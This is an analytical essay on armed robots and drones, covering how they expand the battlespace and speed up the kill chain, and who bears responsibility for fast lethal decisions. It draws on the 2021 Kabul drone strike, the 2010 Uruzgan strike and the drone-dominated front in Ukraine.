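# Armed robots, the expanding battlespace and human responsibility for fast combat decisions

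## What it means to expand the battlespace, speed up combat and answer for a decision

Armed robots are uncrewed machines that carry weapons. Some fly, drive or float, while others stand at a border and turn in place. The term covers machines that a distant person steers and fires, as well as machines that do part or all of this themselves. Armies want them mainly for work that human bodies do badly, such as watching a road for 24 hours without sleep or reacting to a missile that is seconds away.

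Writers on military robotics have long expected robots to let a force fight over more ground and for longer, and to speed up combat until people have too little time to decide anything. The faster pace raises a moral worry because, if an attack unfolds faster than anyone can think about it, it is hard to name who judged it to be right or who should answer for it if it was wrong.

### Where the claim comes from

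*Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams 2001), an early version of this argument, predicted weapons "too fast, too small, too numerous" and a battlefield too complicated for people to direct. Speed is only part of the difficulty, because someone supervising a thousand slow drones may be as lost as someone supervising a single very fast one. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, published the article in 2001 and again ten years later.

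Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who worked with US Army funding, used the prediction to argue for robots. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he granted that the armed drones of the late 2000s, the Predator and the Reaper, fired only under direct human supervision. But he thought the rising tempo of battle was pushing machines towards the final decision to kill, because remote operators had less and less time to make an informed choice. He also thought robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they have no fear and no wish for revenge. Adams's title calls the change a decline, but Arkin quotes Adams's sentence in at least three papers, each time in a list of the advantages of machines, to support the point that they can take in more information before firing than a person can.

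In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote that robots would expand the battlespace over larger and more difficult terrain, that each would do the work of many soldiers, and that they had a clear advantage over people as conflicts sped up. The first worry they listed was who would be responsible, and they later named the candidates: the designers, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the robot's controller or supervisor, the field commander, the US President and the robot itself. They noted that a military could simply stipulate that the commanding officer is responsible, but that this may be too simple if, for example, poor testing let a design fault through.

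These were mostly forecasts. In 2008, soldiers still fired the guns on American ground robots from a safe distance. Lin and colleagues used a civilian example to show how machines can act too fast for their human supervisors. In the summer of 2003, a single fallen tree set off a cascade of computer-initiated blackouts across the eastern United States and Canada, and people had practically no time to step in.

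Arkin's later essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from about 2013, lists the benefits that militaries expect from robots, including a larger battlespace, longer reach and faster response. But the list also includes "persistent stare", meaning constant video surveillance, which gives people *more* time to decide and lets more of them watch the target. So the same drone can shorten or lengthen the time people have to decide, and the hardware alone doesn't determine which happens in a given attack.

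### Distance, area and duration

The *battlespace* is the area, airspace, waters and period of time in which a force can find and attack an enemy, or come under attack itself. Because time is part of the definition, a force can expand its battlespace without moving at all. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Frontiers of Physically Intelligent Agents*, use the phrase for operations that last longer and cover larger areas, and they list the individual soldier's longer reach as a separate benefit. It helps to keep all of these apart:

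- Distance, or *reach*, is how far from its own people a force can strike. A drone operator in Nevada who drops a bomb in Afghanistan has enormous reach.
- Area is how much ground, air or water the force can cover at once.
- Duration, or *persistence*, is how long a machine can stay over or in an area, watching or ready to strike.

Reach and persistence don't always go together. A cruise missile has great reach but almost no persistence, while a sentry gun on a border can wait for months but can't hit anything beyond its field of fire.

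Increases in range and watch time also multiply each other. A drone with a range of 10 kilometres can cover a circle of about 314 square kilometres around its operator. Doubling the range quadruples the area to about 1,257 square kilometres. Watching the larger circle for twenty-four hours instead of six means there is sixteen times as much to monitor, measured as area multiplied by hours. If the number of people stays the same, software has to do most of the monitoring.

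Distance, area and duration make human judgement harder in different ways. A distant operator sees the place only through sensors. A larger area contains more possible targets, so it requires more decisions. On a long mission, hours or days can pass between the order that sends a machine out and the moment it fires, and conditions at the target may have changed by then.

Distance also has an advantage that critics of drones sometimes overlook. A soldier under fire who is unsure what he is looking at has a strong reason to shoot first. A robot can take the risk in his place, and Arkin bases much of his case on the argument that a machine with no need to protect itself can hold its fire when the identification is doubtful. Commanders decide whether to use the machine that way.

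### The kill chain and its tempo

The *kill chain* is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* gives a short version (detecting, targeting, striking) and traces the ambition to accelerate it back to Soviet military planners of the 1980s. The US military commonly uses a six-step version, and software shortens some steps much more than others.

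1. Find. Somebody notices a possible target in the images or signals that sensors collect. Software saves a great deal of time here. The American Security Project, a think tank, describes how the Pentagon's Project Maven used machine learning to pick out Islamic State targets in drone imagery and passed them to human decision-makers.
2. Fix. The force works out exactly where the target is. Software can match an image to map coordinates in moments.
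3. Track. The force keeps hold of the target while it moves. An algorithm can follow a car through hours of video that would tire an analyst.
4. Target. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the legal limits and decide whether to attack. Software can do the matching and the estimates quickly. The judgement itself (is this the right person, and is the expected harm acceptable?) is slow, and software shortens it mainly by leaving people less to think about.
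5. Engage. The weapon fires or flies. Physics sets most of the duration. *Last-mile guidance*, which steers a drone in the final stretch to a target that a human has already chosen, mostly makes a hit more likely.
6. Assess. The force looks at the result and decides whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after.

A single machine can do nearly all of this. Arkin notes that the US Navy describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment.

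*Tempo* is the rate at which a force completes the cycle. Suppose one cycle takes two hours, including ten minutes for people to decide, and new software cuts everything else to five minutes. The decision still takes ten minutes, but its share of the cycle has grown from a twelfth to two thirds. For a commander in a hurry, human decision time is now the obvious place to save more time.

Having more targets creates the same pressure. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target can judge six an hour. If software supplies sixty an hour, the force can let fifty-four of them wait, find nine more officers, or give each target one minute. Only the last option reduces the thought given to each attack. A force can therefore fight at a higher tempo and still decide carefully if it pays for enough people to make the decisions, although one attraction of robots for militaries is that they need fewer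 people.

This is why the worry has spread from robots to *decision-support systems*, software that gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for humans to approve. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries want these systems partly to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it. The ICRC also reports the counterargument that faster and wider analysis can help a force obey the law and spare civilians. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe AI as already part of everyday military work, from surveillance to targeting. Yet legal scholars have mostly written about weapons that fire by themselves, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) object in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention.

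### What the human does

A person can have one of three jobs in relation to the machine. Military writers describe these jobs in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

A person *in the loop* must approve each attack before the weapon fires. A person *on the loop* supervises a machine that attacks by itself, and can stop it. A person *out of the loop* chooses the kind of target, the area and the hours in advance, and after launch the machine carries out the attack alone. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. It may have a supervisor, but nobody approves each attack.

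The practical difference between approving and supervising an attack is what happens when the human does nothing. If she hesitates or looks at the wrong screen, an attack that needs her approval does not happen, but one she only supervises goes ahead. A supervisor's veto is also useful only if she has time to notice the problem, understand it and reach the control before the weapon hits.

In 2008, Lin and colleagues wrote that the laws of war and the rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target", but that a force may deploy robots precisely because they act faster than humans can. Requiring a soldier to watch every action would defeat much of the purpose of using a robot. Lin and colleagues offered two arguments for relaxing the requirement. One is that a system like the Phalanx is a last defence against an imminent threat, so the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. The other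 is that a well-tested program for identifying targets is a kind of proxy for human eyes, because engineers wrote it.

The proxy argument seems the weaker of the two, at least on the question of responsibility. Engineers who write such a program judge a class of objects, perhaps years before the attack, rather than the particular vehicle on the road. Somebody still has to decide that the program is good enough for the place where the force sends it, and that decision belongs to whoever sets the task.

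A soldier who lays a landmine sets its task in advance, and nobody approves the explosion. Lin and colleagues point out that landmines are generally banned partly because no human has eyes on the target. Some writers still treat the loss of the human role as a break with all earlier warfare. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* leaves out landmines when it contrasts advanced AI with the stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb, which changed how people fought but left humans as the only decision-makers.

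Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person exercises judgement, because they may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists it among the ways decision-support software can degrade the human judgement that lawful attacks depend on. When this happens, the approver's signature still shows an investigator who had the authority to decide, but not how much judgement that person exercised.

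### Where the hurry comes from

Time pressure in combat has two sources. *Inherent* time pressure comes from the threat. If a missile will reach a ship in twenty seconds, the crew has twenty seconds to respond, and no policy can extend that. *Induced* time pressure comes from a choice about how fast to fight, for example when a headquarters wants a certain number of strikes a day or wants to work through targets as quickly as its software lists them. An analyst there could spend another hour on one name without a missile arriving as a result.

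The argument from the Phalanx applies only when the time pressure is inherent in the situation. A ship's crew can reasonably say that they would have drowned without a faster machine, but a headquarters has no such defense when the pressure comes from a quota it set itself. Human Rights Watch makes the corresponding legal point that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping the checks.

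Arkin writes that the pressure of battlefield tempo is "forcing" autonomy forward, but he doesn't distinguish inherent pressure from pressure that armies create, partly by buying the very systems he describes. A fair reply is that an army loses lives if it fights more slowly than its enemy, so one side's choice becomes an inherent pressure on the other. This argument is strong for two forces shooting at each other, and for missile defence in particular, but much weaker when the target is a house, or a man who doesn't know that anyone is watching him.

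Some cases fall in between. A target about to drive away creates real urgency, but the attacker can let it go and look for it again tomorrow, so most of that pressure is induced. A truck about to blow up at a gate, by contrast, creates inherent pressure. People may also mistakenly believe there is a truck bomb, and then they hurry just as much.

### Who answers for it

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. Suppose a missile kills a family in a house that an armed group used as a weapons store until last month.

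- The drone pilot bears *causal* responsibility. He fired the missile, on an order that he had no reason to doubt.
- An analyst bears *moral* responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame. That morning he saw children in the yard, and he kept quiet because his shift was nearly over.
- The state bears *legal* responsibility. Its forces had the information and failed to use it, so it owes the relatives reparation.
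- The unit's commander bears the *responsibility of office*. She was asleep and knew nothing, but because of the post she holds she must explain what happened, change the procedure and perhaps resign.

In many attacks, one person bears more than one of these kinds of responsibility. When different people bear them, observers can agree on every fact and still disagree about who was responsible, because one is asking who deserves blame and another is asking who should pay compensation.

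Blame is the most demanding of the four. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, it usually requires knowledge and control, meaning that the person knew what they were doing, or should have found out, and could have acted otherwise. Speed reduces both, because an operator with ten seconds cannot learn or do much. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a harm that someone ought to answer for when no human meets these conditions. The common demand for *meaningful human control* is that some person have enough information, time and power over an attack to answer for it.

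But someone may still be to blame even if there was no time to act at the last moment. A driver who hits a child at twice the speed limit can't excuse himself by saying he had no time to brake, because he chose the speed. Similarly, where the time pressure was induced, blame can shift from the operator to the people who set the pace, if they knew or should have known how it would affect the checking. Where the pressure was inherent, there may be nobody else to blame, or only whoever left the crew with a badly tested machine.

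Arkin believes that a robot has no moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for its use. That seems right, but it does not specify which human. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) counts a clear assignment of responsibility among the "daunting problems" still to solve. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) had already presented one approach, a prototype that advises operators of their responsibility before the mission starts. This suits the person who sets a task in advance, but it helps less with what an operator learns, or fails to learn, once the machine is in the air.

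The law of war has its own answers, and three of them recur whenever an attack goes wrong.

The duty to take *precautions in attack* requires doing everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places this duty on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available, so the source of the time pressure matters.

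*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, of crimes by their subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. It requires a crime by a subordinate, so an honest mistake or a malfunction will usually not be enough.

*State responsibility* means that a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation when they break the law, even if no court has found an individual guilty.

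For any particular attack, these distinctions come down to four questions:

1. How far and for how long did the machines extend combat?
2. How much time did people have to decide, and did the threat or somebody's choice set the limit?
3. Which human decided what: who set the task, who approved the target, and who could have stopped the strike?
4. Who answered for the result, and in which sense of the word?

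## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021: hours of watching and a hurried decision

On 29 August 2021, US forces fired a missile from a drone at a parked car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had followed the car for eight hours, and people rather than software had picked it out. Arkin expected constant surveillance to provide more time and more observers. The team that ordered the strike had both and still mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

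### How a distant crew watches one street

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller aircraft with cameras, a targeting laser and missiles. A pilot flies it from a ground station, and a sensor operator in the next seat aims the cameras and the laser. Most American missions use two crews. One sits near the runway and handles take-off and landing by direct radio. The other, often in Nevada, takes over by satellite once the aircraft is in the air.

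The satellite link lets a pilot control the Reaper from far away, but it adds a delay. A signal climbs about 36,000 kilometres to the satellite and comes back down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. The pilot's command makes that trip once and the video showing its effect makes it again, so distance alone adds half a second. Processing the video usually brings the total to between one and two seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in each of those seconds.

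A Reaper with a light load can stay airborne for more than twenty hours. Crews hand over at the end of a shift, and another aircraft takes over when fuel runs low, so a force can keep a camera on one street for days. Many people can watch the video at once. An analyst, a military lawyer and a commander can follow it from three different countries and talk to the crew by radio or typed chat. The crew gets more help than a pilot alone in a cockpit, but it also acts on the judgements of people it may never meet.

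### The white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, attacked Kabul airport, where US troops were evacuating people before their own withdrawal. He killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, according to the official summary of the inquiry into the strike, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; "CIVCAS" means civilian casualties).

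General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of US Central Command, gave the fullest public timeline in a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. A *strike cell*, a team that compares intelligence with live video and directs attacks, was responsible for stopping them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team worked from Qatar. On the morning of 29 August, the military had as many as six Reapers watching a compound that it linked to ISIS-K.

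- 8:52 a.m. A white Corolla stopped at the compound. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him.
- 9:05. The car picked up another man, who also carried a bag.
- 9:35. It reached a building with an office of Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for it, but the cell did not know that.
- 11:19. The men unloaded bags and jugs. At about this time, intelligence came in that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.
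- 12:11 p.m. The car stopped at another office building and stayed for over an hour.
- 2:00. It returned to the aid office, where men later filled the trunk with items that the cell took for explosives. Reporters for *The New York Times* afterwards concluded that these were water containers.
- 3:47. The car left with four men in it. Ahmadi dropped off the last of his passengers at 4:39.
- 4:51. He backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the cell took him for an accomplice.
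- 4:53. A single Hellfire missile hit the car.

The strike cell reported two adult men at the scene, one inside the car and one outside. But the courtyard was part of Ahmadi's family home. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, named the ten dead. Ahmadi died with his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10, and his cousin Naser, 30. The other five, Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya, were small children.

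### How each stop became evidence

The Air Force Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed *confirmation bias*, the habit of reading new facts as support for what one already believes. (This differs from automation bias, because nobody here was deferring to a machine's advice.) For example, Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) notes that the airport bomber had carried his explosives in a computer bag. When the cell saw a computer bag change hands, "it wasn't lost on people", the Inspector General said.

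An observation supports a suspicion only if a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to produce it. Suppose a bomber is four times as likely as another driver to stop at a particular house, but both are equally likely to collect passengers, carry bags and unload jugs. The stop multiplies the odds of guilt by four and the other acts leave them unchanged, so after eight hours the case is no stronger than it was at 8:52. If the watchers mistakenly treat each of those three ordinary acts as doubling the odds, they multiply the odds by thirty-two instead of four, and the extra hours of video make them more confident without making them better informed.

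The message about supplies did match what the men were doing when it arrived, and a careful analyst would have given it some weight. But it was useful only if it referred to this car. The Inspector General thought that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the cell had wrongly tied it to "that house and that car". McKenzie defended the link to the house, insisting that the compound did belong to ISIS-K and pointing out that someone fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later. Even if he is right, people may stop at a house for a few minutes without belonging to the group that uses it.

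The same habit continued after the strike. The blast produced a large fireball, which the military said indicated explosives in the car. McKenzie's investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank just behind the car.

### Eight hours for the car and two minutes for the courtyard

McKenzie told reporters that "this was not a rushed strike", and later in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions fit. The cell spent 481 minutes assessing whether the car was a threat, but it had only two minutes, including the missile's flight, to find out who was in the courtyard, because nobody had known that Ahmadi would drive there.

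When investigators later reviewed the video from just before the launch, they saw a child in the compound two minutes before the crew fired, which by McKenzie's timeline is about when the car pulled in. Nobody noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The Inspector General argued that the image was not "100 percent obvious" even to people who knew what to look for. The footage that the Pentagon released in 2022 partly supports him. ClickOnDetroit (2022) describes about 25 minutes of video in which indistinct figures move in or near the target area. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, CNN) reports that the CIA sent a warning about civilians after the launch, seconds before the impact.

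Some of the time pressure came from the strike cell's choice of when to fire, although this is easier to see now than it was at 4:51. The officers believed that a bomb was a few minutes' drive from a crowded airport, and if they had been right, the threat itself would have created the pressure. McKenzie said the cell fired when it did because the car was standing still, which he thought would reduce the danger to bystanders. This was a serious reason, since a missile fired at a moving car in a busy street can also kill people. But the car had just backed into a courtyard and was not driving towards the airport, and McKenzie also said that the Americans had closed the gates for a time because of such threats. The cell could have kept watching for another ten minutes, at the risk of a worse shot later.

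The self-defence rules also set a lower standard for a strike. Before a planned counterterrorism strike, analysts typically spend days or more recording a target's *pattern of life*, meaning where he goes and who lives around him. On this day the standard was "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat. A few days of watching the house would very probably have shown a family with children.

### The inquiry, and the decision to punish nobody

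The Pentagon defended the strike for almost three weeks, although Central Command's own staff had known much sooner that it had killed civilians. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, one witness learned about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been in the courtyard, hidden from view, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous" on 1 September. McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* published its reconstruction.

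Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new investigation. The Inspector General interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken a direct part, and reported in November. He found that those involved had sincerely believed there was a threat, but that the car, its driver and its contents had posed none. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. One communication problem was that the teams operating the aircraft could add context for the strike cell only by typing it into a secure chat.

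His recommendations were about procedure. The military should guard against confirmation bias, share more of the overall picture during an operation, and review how it checks for civilians before a strike. Army Times (2021) describes the most concrete idea, a "red team" whose members sit with the strike cell and have the job of questioning its conclusions. The recommendations covered only hurried defensive strikes in cities. (The Pentagon later set up wider civilian-harm teams, and then cut them.)

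He left the question of punishment open. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes him as saying "That is commander business", though he mentioned retraining, loss of credentials and dismissal as possible measures. Austin asked two four-star generals, McKenzie and General Richard Clarke of Special Operations Command, for their recommendations. Neither proposed action against anyone, and Austin took no further action. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing* records Kirby's explanation that December. He said that the strike was a breakdown in process, without negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, and that there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability".

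McKenzie had told the press in September that he was "fully responsible" for the strike. Three months later, he was one of the two officers whose advice determined whether anyone would face consequences for it.

Human Rights Watch (2021) objected to the outcome and to the full report remaining classified. In its view, there was compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible precautions, which is the legal test, and it distrusted the military's decision to clear itself. The government promised to pay the relatives and move them out of Afghanistan. About a year after the strike, 11 of the 144 people it had promised to help had reached the United States, according to a lawyer's count in the Washington Examiner.

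### Uruzgan, where officers did face discipline

An earlier strike shows that the military can trace a shared mistake to particular people when it wants to. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three Chinook helicopters flew US special forces out of a base in Uruzgan province (Geographical Imaginations, *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, 2020). When three vehicles appeared on the roads, the Americans feared that Taliban fighters were coming to attack them.

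At least three groups had to interpret what these vehicles were doing. A crew in Nevada flew a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, above them. In Florida, *screeners*, whose job is to analyse drone video, watched the same footage. The soldiers in Afghanistan depended on what others told them. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes their air controller on the need for positive identification "to start dropping". He was stating a legal condition for an attack, but a crew that hears it also learns which answer the people on the ground are hoping for. Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) uses the case to study how the participants worked out the attack's legality during the operation, and disputes the claim that the law of war alone is enough to protect civilians.

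People watching the video saw two children among the vehicles before the strike. The Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" the signs of civilians, according to the military summary that Stars and Stripes reported, and the crew's reports led commanders to expect an attack. Army helicopters then fired on the convoy, which was carrying about 30 civilians. As many as 23 of them died.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". CTV News reports that he also blamed commanders in Afghanistan for flawed analysis. The military reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones, according to a press report reposted by Planned Society (2010). Such career penalties are much less serious than a trial, but they are more than anyone is known to have received for the Kabul strike.

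### Too many hands, or a good record of each?

The Inspector General described the Kabul strike as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". On this reading, people were responsible, but they shared the responsibility among so many that no one's part was large enough to punish. One person matched the intelligence to the compound, another judged the cargo to be explosives, others reported the courtyard clear, and a commander relied on all of them. If each judgement was reasonable given the one before it, disciplining any one person would punish them for other people's errors as well as their own. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and remote warfare makes it worse by involving more people.

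This is a good argument against criminal charges but a weak explanation of why nobody was even reprimanded. The Uruzgan strike had just as many participants, scattered over two continents, and McHale still identified specific people who had discounted specific warnings. Something else must explain the different outcomes. It may partly be that nobody noticed the child in time in the Kabul strike, whereas the Uruzgan crew played down signs that others had reported. It may also partly be sympathy for a force that had lost 13 people three days earlier, which Kirby openly gave as a consideration.

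The other reading starts from the video, chat logs and radio traffic that drone operations leave behind, which an investigator can compare with sworn interviews. McHale's file on Uruzgan runs to more than 1,400 pages and includes remarks that the drone's remote crew made to one another. For Kabul, the Inspector General could reconstruct what the team knew and when. A pilot who bombs a house on a single pass leaves far less evidence. *I am suing CentCom for aerial footage* (Savage, 2021) notes that the government had declassified an "unusual volume" of information about Kabul, though Savage had to go to court for the video.

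That reading is stronger, though a record helps only those who are allowed to see it. Outsiders still can't settle who approved the Kabul strike. McKenzie said the commander of the strike cell held the authority to fire. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, citing the Inspector General, says General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, approved the strike. The two accounts may be compatible, but the public briefings don't explain how. The investigators had the classified file and the witnesses, so they could know who approved the strike.

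Kirby also reasoned as if accountability required misconduct. Blame may require something like misconduct, but the responsibility of office doesn't, and the Inspector General had listed measures that would suit it, such as the loss of a post or a credential. His findings point to decisions made before 29 August as well. Officers had set up the strike cell so that the aircraft teams could only type their doubts, and had given no one the job of arguing that the driver might be innocent. The officers who made these arrangements, or left them in place, didn't have to decide within two minutes.

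## The front in Ukraine: how drones and ground robots widened the zone of combat

A large team with up to six Reapers followed a single car in Kabul. Russian and Ukrainian crews fly far cheaper drones along a front of more than 700 miles in Ukraine, and they attack almost anything that moves in the belt around it, which soldiers call the *kill zone*.

Neither army planned to fight this way. According to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), Russia invaded in February 2022 with large columns of armoured vehicles, and Ukraine had no real drone industry. A former sergeant who later commanded 26 drone crews told NPR that nobody had trained operators at first, so a unit would give the controls to a driver or whoever asked to try. President Volodymyr Zelensky now says Ukraine will make 10 million drones in 2026. Russia will probably make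 more than 7 million.

Before drones, armies could already shoot this far with artillery, which normally reaches about 25 kilometres. But a gun crew fires at a spot on the map, and a car may have driven on before the shell lands. Most short-range drones carry a live camera, which lets the pilot hit a moving vehicle or person, according to *Deadly drones* (2025) by the United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU). The zone deepened as pilots became able to hit moving targets farther behind the line.

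### From a few kilometres to about 25

Commanders, officials and analysts have published many estimates of the zone's depth, measured from the front line towards the rear:

- 2023 and 2024. A drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* (2026) remembers 3 to 5 kilometres. The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026) puts the initial depth at 5 to 10. But some Ukrainian sources remember only 500 metres to 2 kilometres in 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). The institute is a Washington think tank that maps the war.
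- May 2025. Euromaidan Press (2025) relayed a Forbes estimate of 25 kilometres for Ukrainian drones behind Russian lines.
- August 2025. The institute gave at least 10 kilometres for Russian drones behind Ukrainian lines.
- May 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) gave 15 to 25 kilometres. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told Levytska (2026), in *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*, that it was 25 or more on each side.
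- July 2026. A Ukrainian corps commander gave 20 to 25 kilometres on both sides and expected 30 by the end of the year, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026) reported.
- October 2026. NPR gave roughly 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on each side.
- November 2026. The French military analyst Clément Molin described a Ukrainian zone reaching up to 30 kilometres into Russian positions.

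Molin's figure is the latest, but DonPress (2026) took it from another news site. Brovdi's has the clearest basis. He used a shared Ukrainian data system that records sorties and successful strikes, and he measured the depth at which strikes are regular and dense rather than how far a single drone can fly. He commands the drones whose success he was measuring, but the institute's independent range for the same month also ends at 25 kilometres. Some officials give much higher figures. Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* reports two Ukrainian estimates from June 2026, one of 20 to 40 kilometres and the other of up to 50 in places.

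The combat zone clearly deepened, but it is unclear by how much. A depth of 25 kilometres is 50 times the lowest figure for 2024 but only two and a half times the highest estimate of the initial depth. The estimates differ partly because the Forbes estimate described the danger to Russian soldiers, while the institute's figure three months later described the danger to Ukrainians.

The area follows from the depth and the length of the front. Seven hundred miles is about 1,130 kilometres, so a belt 25 kilometres deep on one side covers about 28,250 square kilometres, roughly the size of Albania. With the same depth on the other side, the total is 56,500. At 2 kilometres on each side it would have been 4,520. Doubling the depth doubles the area, because the front stays the same length. (It doesn't quadruple, as it would for a single crew, because along a front the neighbouring crews already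 cover most of the ground to the left and right.)

Rob Lee, an analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile of front in many places, mostly underground in groups of two to four. Their main job is to spot Russians and report them to drone crews farther back. This is the first step of the kill chain, and others carry out the attack.

### How the drones got farther

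The most common weapon is the *first-person-view drone*, or FPV. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's nose and flies it into the target, where it explodes. It weighs a few pounds, and a radio-controlled one costs a few hundred dollars. Typical models reached 5 to 15 kilometres, and both armies then extended that range, mostly by improving the link between the drone and its pilot.

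- A *relay drone* hovers between the pilot and the attacking drone and passes on the signal. With relays, Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged FPV, can fly up to 50 kilometres.
- A *fibre-optic drone* unwinds a thin cable behind it. Since it doesn't use radio, jamming has no effect, and it can fly among trees that would block a signal, although the cable sometimes snags. In early spring 2025 Russian crews could strike about 7 kilometres away with these drones, and by the summer about 20.
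- A *carrier drone* takes several small drones part of the way and releases them, so they spend their own batteries only on the last part of the trip.
- A satellite terminal removes the need for a chain of relays altogether.

Russia tried the satellite link at scale in January 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian crews put terminals for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, on cheap drones and hunted vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine, which began to hamper Russia's long-range strikes within weeks.

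Ukraine depends on SpaceX too. By May 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian trucks more than 160 kilometres behind the front. In late November, outages in Starshield, SpaceX's network for government users, caused Ukraine to lose more drones and cancel some missions, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), citing the institute's daily assessment. People outside both armies can therefore change how far those armies reach, as SpaceX's decision in February did within a day.

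The zone can also become easier to cross. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions, though a year earlier neither army could bring such vehicles close. In September the Ukrainians began a larger attack near Lyman, Operation Vivaldi, after striking Russian supply roads with medium-range drones. They targeted Russian drone pilots as the assault began. The institute's George Barros, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), concluded that heavy vehicles can move again where an army creates the right conditions. Creating those conditions takes a well-supplied force and weeks of preparation, so most soldiers still cross on foot.

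### Robots on the ground and at sea

Ground robots were used at first mainly for transport. These low, remotely steered carts on tracks or wheels bring in food and ammunition and take out the wounded. Some now carry machine guns and, according to NPR, attack regularly. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. Its parent corps later said that one armed robot had helped to hold a position for 45 days, returning periodically for maintenance.

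These accounts come from the units themselves, which like to advertise their successes. Even if the accounts are accurate, people had to steer, recharge and repair the machines. But a robot with a machine gun can stay in one place and threaten anyone who approaches, while a small flying drone's battery runs down within an hour.

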